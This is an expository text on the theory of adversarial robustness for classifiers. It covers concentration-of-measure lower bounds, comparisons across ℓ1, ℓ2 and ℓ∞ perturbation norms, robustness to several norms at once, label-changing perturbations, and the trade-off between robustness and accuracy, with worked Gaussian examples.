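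Diochnos and colleagues studied uniformly random strings of n bits, where distance is the number of flipped bits. They proved that, for large n, about 1.17√n flips raise the error-region risk of any classifier from 1% to at least 50%, and 2.34√n raise it to 99%. For every n, 1.52√n and 3.04√n flips are enough for the same increases.

The constant comes from the number of 1s in a random string, which has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. The hardest set to reach is a ball around one string, such as all strings with very few 1s. In the 1% of strings with the fewest 1s, the count is at most about n/2 − 1.17√n, so a typical string needs 1.17√n flips to reach that set. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, or 1.2% of the string.

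### A theorem for any concentrated space

The same three researchers gave a general version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, again for error-region risk. The concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that can lie more than distance b from a set with probability at least 1/2. They proved that if a classifier's standard risk exceeds α(b), its error-region risk at budget b is more than 1/2.

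Suppose, for contradiction, that at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error. The points within b of this half would then include everything except a set of probability at most α(b). The errors have total probability greater than α(b), so at least one of them would be within b of an input in this half, which contradicts the assumption.

For the standard normal distribution, α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), which falls below 1% at about b = 2.33. The theorem thus gives the same answer as the isoperimetric inequality, but its proof requires knowing much less about the shape of the worst set.

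In many families of spaces, when distances are scaled so that a typical point has length about 1, α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. A budget slightly above

√( ln(k₁/μ) / (k₂n) )

then makes the risk at least 1/2, where μ is the standard risk. The budget shrinks like 1/√n if μ stays fixed. It still goes to zero if μ falls as the dimension grows, as long as μ falls more slowly than exponentially. The sphere and the uniform cube are such families. So are all distributions with independent coordinates if distance is the number of changed coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, however, and the theorem leaves open whether image distributions are concentrated.

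### Bounds that also cover perfect classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues tried to get closer to real images by assuming that a generator produces them. A generator is a function g that turns a vector z of d standard normal numbers into an image. They assume that g is smooth, for example that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t. A classifier of images then also divides up the space of z, where the Gaussian inequality applies. If the classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images, the probability that a perturbation of norm at most ε can change its prediction is at least

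1 − √(π/2) · e^(−ε²/(2L²)).

At ε = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √d, a perturbation of size 2L is small relative to an image when L is far below √d.

This is prediction-change risk, so the theorem also covers classifiers that make no errors. But g can produce the perturbed image used in the proof. If the classifier labels every image g can produce correctly, its prediction changes only because the true label does. For example, the adversary may have changed a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which the classifier correctly labels as a dog.

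Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the corrupted-instance definition, the same as R_ε. They consider inputs in the unit cube and a class whose density is never more than U times the uniform density. If the classifier assigns that class's label to at most half of the cube's volume, the probability that an input from the class is mislabelled or can be made so with an ℓ2 budget of ε is at least

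1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension n, but the cube's diagonal grows as √n and is about 55 for n = 3,072.

The formula's guarantee weakens as U grows, and U can be extremely large. Suppose the two classes are uniform on separate small cubes, one where all 3,072 coordinates are below 1/2 and one where they are all above 1/2. Then U = 2^3072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. A linear classifier that checks whether the average coordinate is above 1/2 has almost no robust risk for ε up to 13.

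*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also uses the corrupted-instance definition. It derives bounds for two equally common classes with light-tailed distributions, and these bounds hold even at zero standard error. Dohmatob attributes most earlier results, including those of Shafahi and colleagues, to nonzero test error. This is not quite right for Shafahi and colleagues, whose theorem requires a spread-out class and a small enough label region but does not require any errors.

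| Work | Distribution | Definition of risk | Covers classifiers with zero standard risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Error region | No |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform on bit strings | Error region | No |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Any concentrated distribution | Error region | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | Prediction change | Yes |
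| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | Corrupted instance | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Light-tailed classes | Corrupted instance | Yes |

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

A classifier of high-dimensional data can be robust despite these theorems, as the concentric spheres show. A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 labels every point correctly, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change that, so its robust risk at a budget of 0.12 is 0. When n = 500, a classifier that mislabels just 1% of the inner sphere would fail on more than half of it at the same budget. The lowest robust risk equals the lowest standard risk here, so all the vulnerability comes from imperfect learning.

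Such a classifier can also be learned. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary was too far in or out along most of its 500 axes, and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, which links two points if the distance between them is no greater than a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimensions, nearly all points on the inner sphere are linked to each other and those on the outer sphere are isolated.

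The bounds are also weak when ε is small. Under the standard normal distribution, a 1% error rate guarantees a robust risk of at least 50% at ε = 2.33 but only 3.4% at ε = 0.5. For ℓ∞ perturbations in the cube, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee at ε = 8/255, even for a uniformly distributed class.

High dimension alone doesn't make vulnerability to small perturbations unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues show this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Any classifier of the original digits also works on the enlarged ones if it first averages each block, and this averaging divides the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation by at least b. The best possible classifier can therefore withstand perturbations b times as large. The images' norms also grow by a factor of b, so its robustness relative to image norm is unchanged. Ordinary networks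 nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digits grew. The theorem implies that this was a failure of training, not a limit set by the data.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 images of digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U. This explanation is plausible, but they could not measure U for either dataset. They also consider it ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the adversary's strength and the metric.

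### How concentrated are image datasets?

Images vary much more in some directions than in others. For a normal distribution with this property, the distance of 2.33 in the Gaussian calculation becomes 2.33 times the largest standard deviation in any direction. The hardest error set to reach is a half-space facing that direction. High variation in a single direction is enough to weaken the guarantee, even if the data vary little in all the others.

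Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST in 2018. They constructed a half-space containing 1% of the digits, along one of the directions in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. They also trained a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance from a digit to the network's nearest error was only 1.3. Any theorem that assumes only a 1% error rate must also hold for the half-space, so it can't guarantee an average distance below 6.59, and the network's error rate therefore didn't require its errors to be as close as they were.

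A second half-space, along a direction with little variation, contained only 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away from them. The location of errors can therefore matter far more than their number. Neither half-space is the error set of a real classifier, and nobody has shown that training could push all errors into the more distant one.

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100-dimensional inputs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They estimated how smooth the generators were and used this to calculate how large a perturbation is enough to change any classifier's prediction on at least a quarter of the images. This limit was 36% of the typical image length for SVHN and 10% for CIFAR-10. The networks they tested were changed by much smaller perturbations: 1.4% for the best network on SVHN, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10,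 a fiftieth of the limit. Their estimate of smoothness was conservative, so the true limit may be lower, but the calculation does not show that the networks had to be this fragile.

### Low-dimensional structure

A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but far fewer numbers may be enough to describe what varies between photographs, such as lighting, pose and object shape. The data would then lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension inside the space of all images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests that such a manifold describes real images better than a uniform high-dimensional sphere. It presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and says that such geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

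The Gaussian calculation shows how much dimension could matter. If the data follow a standard normal distribution on a flat k-dimensional subspace, a typical input has length √k, but at least half of the inputs lie within distance 2.33 of a 1% error set for any k. That distance is 4% of the typical length for k = 3,072 and 23% for k = 100. For k = 20 it is 52%, a perturbation that few people would call small.

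An adversary can also move an input off the subspace, but a classifier can remove that part of the perturbation by projecting the input back onto the subspace, which never makes the perturbation longer. For a curved manifold, Fawzi and colleagues replace each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. If the adversary moves a generated image by ε, the replacement is at most ε from the perturbed image, because the original is itself that close, and so it is at most 2ε from the original. This makes any classifier at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as it is to those that stay on the manifold.

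Fawzi and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be to change an ordinarily trained network's predictions on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images. The required size was 0.59% of the typical image norm when the perturbed image had to be one that a generative model could produce, but only 0.02% without that restriction. For a network of the same design, adversarial training reduced this difference from a factor of about 30 to a factor of about 4. Most of the ordinary network's weakness was therefore to perturbations that moved images off the generative model's manifold, where the network had no training examples.

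Other theorems derive adversarial examples from properties of the network rather than the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses concentration of measure on the group of rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. It also cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that adversarial examples exist for trained networks of depth two. These results can explain why particular networks are fragile, but they do not give a lower bound on the robust risk of other classifiers.

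The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to every way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it. If images came from a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional input, tiny perturbations would change what people see in most of them. Assuming that human vision withstands such perturbations, Fawzi and colleagues conclude that natural images can't come from a generator of that kind.

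## How the choice of norm changes the gap

The previous section mostly measured perturbations in ℓ2. The same budget can be harmless in one norm and very damaging in another. For a linear classifier we can calculate the difference exactly.

### Dual norms

For the classifier sign(w·x), a perturbation δ changes the score w·x by w·δ. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·u over all u of norm at most 1, and every perturbation of norm at most ε is ε times such a u. Because −u has the same norm as u, the adversary can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖*, and some perturbation achieves this. An input with label +1 therefore keeps its label under attack only if its score is larger than ε‖w‖*.

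| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of w | Most harmful perturbation | Drop in score for w = (3, 4), ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: the largest weight | Spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight | 4 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: the Euclidean length | Move straight against w | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: the sum of the weights' sizes | Move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight | 7 |

When the budget ε is small, the gradient of a network's loss takes the place of w. Bungert and Stinson credit Finlay and Oberman with observing that min-max training then amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty equal to ε times the average dual norm of that gradient.

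### Two normal classes in 100 dimensions

Suppose the two classes are equally common and follow N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), where I is the identity covariance: the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. For class +1, the score w·x is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The adversary causes an error when the score is at most ε‖w‖*, and class −1 is the mirror image, so

R_ε(f) = Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂ ),

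where Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t) is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution.

Let d = 100, let every coordinate of μ be 0.2, and let ε = 0.1. The Bayes classifier weights all coordinates equally, so we can take w = (1, …, 1). Then w·μ = 20 and ‖w‖₂ = 10, so the standard risk is Q(2) = 2.3%.

| Norm | Dual norm of w | Drop in score | Robust risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.1 | Q(1.99) = 2.3% | 0.05 |
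| ℓ2 | 10 | 1 | Q(1.9) = 2.9% | 0.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 100 | 10 | Q(1) = 15.9% | 13.6 |

The order of the three risks is the same for every classifier and distribution. At equal ε, the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball contains both, so an ℓ∞ adversary can make any perturbation the other two can. The size of the difference depends on the dimension d. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball has ℓ2 length ε√d and ℓ1 length εd, here 1 and 10. If we raise the ℓ2 budget to 1 or the ℓ1 budget to 10, the robust risk of this classifier is again 15.9%.

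The factor for converting ε between norms depends on the classifier, so it is not always √d. If w has a single nonzero weight, all three dual norms are equal, and so are the three robust risks at the same ε. Comparisons across norms therefore depend on the radius chosen for each. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, tests CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The corners of that ℓ∞ ball have ℓ2 length 1.74 and ℓ1 length 96, so the ℓ2 ball nearly reaches them and the ℓ1 ball falls far short. But the ℓ1 ball also lets the adversary change twelve colour values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ ball does not allow.

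### The lowest robust risk for normal data

Bhagoji and colleagues found the lowest robust risk of any classifier, linear or not, when the classes are N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ). The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Lengths are now in standard deviations:

‖y‖_Σ = √( yᵀ Σ⁻¹ y ).

Split μ into z + y, where z is a perturbation within the budget and y is the remainder. Choose z so that ‖y‖_Σ is as small as possible, and call this smallest value α. The theorem is

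R*_ε = Q(α).

The adversary can cancel z but not y. If the adversary subtracts z from every class +1 input and adds it to every class −1 input, the classes become N(y, Σ) and N(−y, Σ). The Bayes risk for telling these apart is Q(α), so no classifier has a robust risk below Q(α).

A linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹y achieves this risk. No perturbation in the ball has a larger product with w than z does, because moving z slightly towards such a perturbation would shorten the remainder y, which is already as short as possible. So w·z equals ε‖w‖*, the largest drop in score that the adversary can cause. The average score of class +1 under attack is then w·μ − w·z = w·y = α². The standard deviation of the score is α, so the robust risk is Q(α). If the whole of μ fits in the ball, y is zero and no classifier can do better than guessing.

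In the 100-dimensional example, the best z under ℓ∞ is 0.1 in every coordinate, and so is the remainder. The remainder has length 1, so the robust risk of 15.9% is the lowest possible. The equal-weight classifier is also optimal for the other two norms, so each gap in the table is the difference between the lowest possible robust risk and the lowest possible standard error.

### Features that the adversary can erase

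An ℓ∞ adversary can shift each feature by up to ε, independently of the others. When Σ is the identity and the means are positive, its best choice is z_i = min(μ_i, ε), which leaves y_i = max(μ_i − ε, 0). If a feature's mean is at most ε, then y_i = 0, because the adversary can give the feature the same distribution in both classes. The optimal robust classifier gives it no weight, although the feature would help on unperturbed inputs.

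Suppose one feature has mean 2 and the other 99 have mean 0.2. The Bayes classifier uses all 100 features and has a standard risk of 0.24%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its robust risk is 31%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a robust risk of Q(1.7) = 4.5%, which is the lowest possible at this budget.

The first increases in ε do the most harm here. As ε rises from 0 to 0.2, α falls from 2.82 to 1.80, because the adversary shrinks a hundred means at once. Raising ε to 0.4 lowers α only to 1.60, because only one mean is left to shrink.

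An ℓ1 adversary does the most damage by attacking the strongest features first. With a budget of 1.8, it can reduce the strongest feature's mean from 2 to 0.2 and leave the weak features unchanged. The best classifier then gives all 100 features equal weight and has a robust risk of 2.3%. The next table gives the robust risk of four sets of weights under each adversary.

| Weights | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ1, ε = 1.8 |
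|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 31% | 6% |
| Strong feature only | 4.5% | 42% |
| All features equal | 79% | 2.3% |
| 20 on the strong feature, 1 on each weak one | 14% | 14% |

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that non-robust features come from a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the shape of the data. The two match when the adversary measures perturbations by ‖·‖_Σ. The best z then points along μ, so y is a scaled-down copy of μ and α = ‖μ‖_Σ − ε. The weights Σ⁻¹y therefore point in the same direction at every budget below ‖μ‖_Σ, so the Bayes classifier is optimal at all of these budgets and robustness doesn't reduce standard accuracy.

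For identity covariance the matching norm is ℓ2, but for other data ℓ2 can be a poor match. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a second, independent feature has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. Together they give a standard risk of 1.3%. The second feature is more reliable, with means two standard deviations from zero. But an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is enough to make it uninformative, and then no classifier can have a robust risk below 15.9%.

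### The boundary formula in other norms

For small ℓ2 budgets ε, a classifier's gap is about ε times the integral of the input density p along its decision boundary. Other norms change the width of the strip of inputs that the adversary can push across the boundary. Near a smooth point, the boundary is almost flat, so, as with a linear score, the adversary can move an input towards the boundary by a Euclidean distance of up to ε‖n‖*, where n is the boundary's unit normal vector at that point.

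Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012) proved the corresponding result for plain volume in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*. If we expand a region by ε times a convex body such as a norm ball, its volume grows by about ε times the integral of ‖n‖* over its surface. For example, expanding a disc of radius 5 by ε = 0.1 adds an area of 2.85 in ℓ1, 3.17 in ℓ2 and 4.04 in ℓ∞. The result holds for every region that satisfies the usual ℓ2 formula. *Existence of Anisotropic Minkowski Content* (2025) cites a three-dimensional region so irregular that the ℓ2 limit doesn't exist, although the limit exists for expansion by any flat disc.

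If the class densities are continuous, we can weight each piece of the boundary by the local density, as in the ℓ2 case:

R_ε(f) − R_0(f) ≈ ε × ( the integral of p(x) · ‖n(x)‖* along the decision boundary ).

Under ℓ∞, ‖n‖* is the ℓ1 norm of the normal, which is 1 where the boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis and √d where the normal points along a diagonal. An ℓ∞ adversary therefore does more harm to classifiers that combine many features than to those that rely on one at a time. Under ℓ1, ‖n‖* is 1 and 1/√d in the same two cases.

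The 100-dimensional example also shows how small a budget must be for the approximation to work. The density integrated along its boundary is 0.054, so the formula predicts gaps of 0.05, 0.5 and 5.4 percentage points. The first two are close to the true values of 0.05 and 0.6, but the third is far below the true value of 13.6. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can move inputs one standard deviation towards the boundary, and the density changes greatly over that distance. The approximation needs ε‖n‖* to be small, and in high dimensions this can fail even when ε is small.

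The norm also determines which boundaries count as smooth. For every norm, Morris and colleagues proved bounds on how far the optimal robust boundary moves, but the better bound, of order ε, requires a boundary that is regular with respect to the adversary's norm. For ℓ∞, an axis-aligned square meets this requirement despite its corners.

### Robustness in several norms at once

The classifier with weights of 20 and 1 in the earlier table is a tolerable compromise between two norms, but for some distributions no useful compromise exists. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) gave an example in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. It has one strong feature x₀, which equals the label y (+1 or −1) with some fixed probability of at least 1/2 and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from N(ηy, 1), where η shrinks like 1/√d. They proved that no classifier can get its robust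 risk, averaged over an ℓ∞ adversary with budget 2η and an ℓ1 adversary with budget 2, below the 1/2 that a constant classifier achieves.

To see why, let d = 100 and η = 0.2. The ℓ∞ adversary can shift the weak features of a class +1 input by −0.4, which changes their means from 0.2 to −0.2 and leaves x₀ unchanged. The ℓ1 adversary can flip x₀ in a class −1 input, a perturbation of ℓ1 norm 2, while the weak features keep their means of −0.2. The two attacked inputs have identical distributions but different labels, so the classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. The same is true with the classes exchanged, so the two robust risks add up to at least 1.

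The ℓ∞ budget in this theorem becomes tiny in high dimensions. With the same scaling, it is 0.04 at d = 10,000, while the ℓ1 budget stays at 2. Tramèr and Boneh say that real data are far more complicated than the theorem assumes and that it need not apply to them.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments, now dated, showed a milder conflict. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 had an accuracy of 71.0% under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the adversary could choose, for each image, between that attack and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of about 7.8. Training on the more damaging of the two attacks raised this to 61.1%. A single network that matched the best network trained for each norm alone, and whose errors under the two attacks fell on the same images, would have reached 66.2%.

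On MNIST, a network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations reached only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking, in which the loss is so flat that gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This does protect against ℓ∞ perturbations, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary can push a few pixels past the threshold. Gradient-free attacks found these perturbations.

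The ranking of defences depends on the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares 30 defences under ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the changed coordinates. One network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations ranks first in ℓ∞ but in the bottom half in the other three norms. Another, trained on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, ranks near the top in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but only 15th in ℓ∞. However, three defences for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rank near the top in all four norms, so a defence can rank well without specialising in one. Ranks only compare defences with each other, so robustness in one norm may still conflict with robustness in another.

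*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports lower robust accuracy when the attack covers all three norms. Both standard and robust error still fell with more training data or a clearer signal.

"Union" accuracy, a score for robustness to several norms, has two meanings. Strict union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm, as *S2O* notes. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracies. A network with 70% accuracy in one norm and 30% in the other would score 50% on that average but at most 30% on the strict measure.

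### Perturbations that change the true label

Robust risk assumes that the original label stays correct throughout the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it, within the budget. One author also edited 50 digits by hand. The researchers then asked 40 people to label the results and counted a label as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

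| Perturbation | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average, automatic | 55% |

A network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 classified the digits altered at that budget. On the automatic examples, it agreed with the original labels 96% of the time but with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct because it concerns the original labels, but at this budget a low R_ε requires the network to give answers that people consider wrong.

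Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the automatically generated ℓ∞ examples with a budget of 0.3 that changed people's labels, an ordinary network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against that budget never did. These percentages come from only about 20 images, but networks trained with larger budgets also matched people's labels less often.

The same caution applies to the optimal transport bound for MNIST's 3s and 7s, which is almost always 0 up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The bound depends only on the dataset's centred, cleaned-up digits, which don't include the altered ones. Some classifier can keep the original labels throughout the balls, but those labels may not be right everywhere in them. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that datasets contain overly robust features, which predict the label even under large perturbations but don't define the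 class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well, even under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4.

The evidence that perturbations change the true label is weaker for photographs at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and an example in which 16/255, twice the usual budget, made a cat look like a shower curtain. It is still reasonable to assume that the label stays constant for most photographs at 8/255, although this assumption is plainly false for MNIST at 0.4.

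### Alternatives to a single norm ball

A smaller perturbation budget avoids changing the true label but excludes many harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible, so any ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that contains the noisy version also contains the pineapple version.

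Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Finding such a distance is as hard as perfect classification, since one labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image by its nearest example. This rules out an aligned distance for practical purposes, but justifying a small ball requires only the weaker claim that nothing inside it changes the label.

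Another approach is to also allow changes that people know to be harmless. When Tramèr and Boneh let the adversary shift CIFAR-10 images by up to 3 pixels and rotate them by up to 30 degrees, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 5.9%. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had only 8.7% accuracy when the adversary could choose between an ℓ∞ attack and a shift and rotation. Training on both attacks raised that figure to 65.7%. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the two kinds of robustness are nearly mutually exclusive in a version of their simple model, because a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

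Even a union of sets can omit obvious attacks. An adversary who combined a partial rotation with a partial ℓ∞ perturbation, with the two fractions adding up to 1, reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing two norm balls this way doesn't help an adversary against a linear classifier, because using a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other lowers the score by at most β times the first maximum drop plus 1 − β times the second, which is never more than the larger of the two drops. This argument doesn't cover rotations, because they don't add a fixed vector to the input.

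The main argument for keeping norm balls is practical. Checking that a perturbation is within budget takes only arithmetic, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed people to relabel their digits, and they acknowledge that a definition relying on human labels has proved difficult to work with. Recent alternatives often stay close to the norm ball. Kim and Kwon soften its boundary with a distance penalty, and *Adversarial Frontiers* adds more norms and a range of budgets. It also addresses a weakness of the usual benchmarks, which rank defences at one fixed ε and can miss changes in the ranking at other budgets.

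Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from large balls by rotating and shifting the training digits before adding ℓ∞ noise. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but the networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

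## When low robust risk costs standard accuracy

For some distributions, one classifier has both the lowest standard risk and the lowest robust risk. The threshold at 0 is such a classifier for the classes N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) at any perturbation budget ε below 1, and one also exists whenever the classes are more than 2ε apart. For other distributions, no Bayes classifier reaches the lowest robust risk, so any classifier that does reach it makes more errors on unperturbed inputs than a Bayes classifier.

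### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution of this second kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and Tramèr and Boneh later used it in their example with two norms. The strong feature, x₁, equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and the d weak features are drawn from N(ηy, 1), with η of order 1/√d.

Each weak feature alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average predicts it accurately. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is normal with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only 0.13% of the time, compared with 5% for the feature x₁.

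An ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 reverses the ranking. The adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which turns N(ηy, 1) into N(−ηy, 1), so their average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The adversary can't change the sign of x₁ with the same budget, because x₁ is always +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for a budget of at least 2η, any classifier with a standard risk of at most δ satisfies

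R_ε(f) ≥ 1 − δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the last term is 19δ, so a classifier with a standard risk of 1% has a robust risk of at least 81%, and one with a standard risk of 4% has a robust risk of at least 24%.

The proof compares attacked inputs with unperturbed ones. Take an input with label +1 and x₁ = +1. After the attack, its weak features look like those of class −1, so it has the same distribution as an unperturbed input of class −1 whose x₁ is wrong. Any prediction that is correct for one is therefore wrong for the other. Let t be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs whose x₁ is wrong, and s its error rate on those whose x₁ is right. Its accuracy under attack is then at most pt + (1 − p)s, while its standard risk is ps + (1 − p)t. Because p is at least ½, this bound is largest for a given standard risk δ when all the errors fall on inputs whose x₁ is wrong. In that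 case t = δ/(1 − p), and the accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p).

The theorem applies to every classifier, however it was trained, so it still holds with more data or a larger model. The classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ has standard and robust risks of 5%, and no classifier has a lower robust risk at this perturbation budget. The lowest robust risk is therefore just under 5 percentage points above the lowest standard risk. This whole difference is extra standard risk, because the optimal robust classifier has equal standard and robust risks.

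The size of the conflict depends on how often the reliable feature is wrong. At p = 1, the sign of x₁ predicts every label correctly with or without an adversary, so the conflict disappears. For any other p, the increase in standard risk is at most 1 − p.

The example also depends on the rule that the original label stays correct. After the shift, the weak features favour the other label, and the Bayes classifier outputs the label that is more probable at the perturbed point. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, with the Bayes classifier as the base, the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk would be zero. The theorem is therefore relevant to a task only if such a shift leaves the correct label unchanged. Tsipras and colleagues think this may be true of image benchmarks. They note that machines are more accurate than people on some of them, and suggest that the machines may use brittle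 features that people ignore.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine trained in the usual way has a standard accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives a classifier that uses only x₁ and has a standard and robust accuracy of p.

### A normal version with 100 coordinates

In the construction above, the adversary can't affect the reliable feature at all. In a more gradual version, every feature is normally distributed. The classes are N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), where μ is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.15 in each of the other 99, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.15.

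The Bayes classifier uses μ as its weights. The Gaussian formula in the previous section gives it a standard risk of Q(1.80) = 3.6% and a robust risk of Q(0.47) = 31.8%. The budget is just large enough to cancel the mean of every weak feature, so the optimal robust classifier uses only the first coordinate. Its standard risk is Q(1) = 15.9% and its robust risk is Q(0.85) = 19.8%.

The optimal robust risk thus exceeds the optimal standard risk by 16.1 percentage points. The optimal robust classifier's robust risk is 3.9 points above its standard risk, which is 12.2 points above the optimal standard risk.

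Whether the loss of standard accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often the adversary attacks. Compared with the Bayes classifier, the optimal robust classifier makes 12.2 more errors per 100 unperturbed inputs and 12.0 fewer per 100 attacked inputs. The Bayes classifier therefore makes fewer errors overall unless the adversary attacks slightly more than half of all inputs.

The next table shows how the optimal robust classifier changes as the budget grows. The angle is measured between its boundary and the Bayes classifier's.

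| Budget ε | Angle | Standard risk | Robust risk | Robust risk of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 10° | 3.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| 0.10 | 27° | 5.5% | 15.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.15 | 56° | 15.9% | 19.8% | 31.8% |

Optimizing for a budget of 0.10 instead of 0 adds only 1.9 points of standard risk, but optimizing for 0.15 adds another 10.4. Someone who faces a budget of 0.15 could do well to use the classifier that is optimal for 0.10. Its robust risk at 0.15 is 22.8%, only 3 points above the minimum, and its standard risk is 5.5%.

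Tsipras and colleagues saw the same kind of cut-off in linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by ε. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the few most correlated pixels was even more robust.

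### How the optimal boundary moves with the budget

On a line, shifting a threshold slightly changes the outcome only for inputs at distance ε from it. For two equally common classes, an optimal threshold must therefore lie where the two class densities are equal, each measured at distance ε inside that class's own region. Pydi and Jog proved in 2019 that this rule gives the optimal robust classifier for two normal distributions and for two triangular ones, and they also solved the uniform case. In each proof they found a coupling that gives a lower bound equal to the classifier's robust risk.

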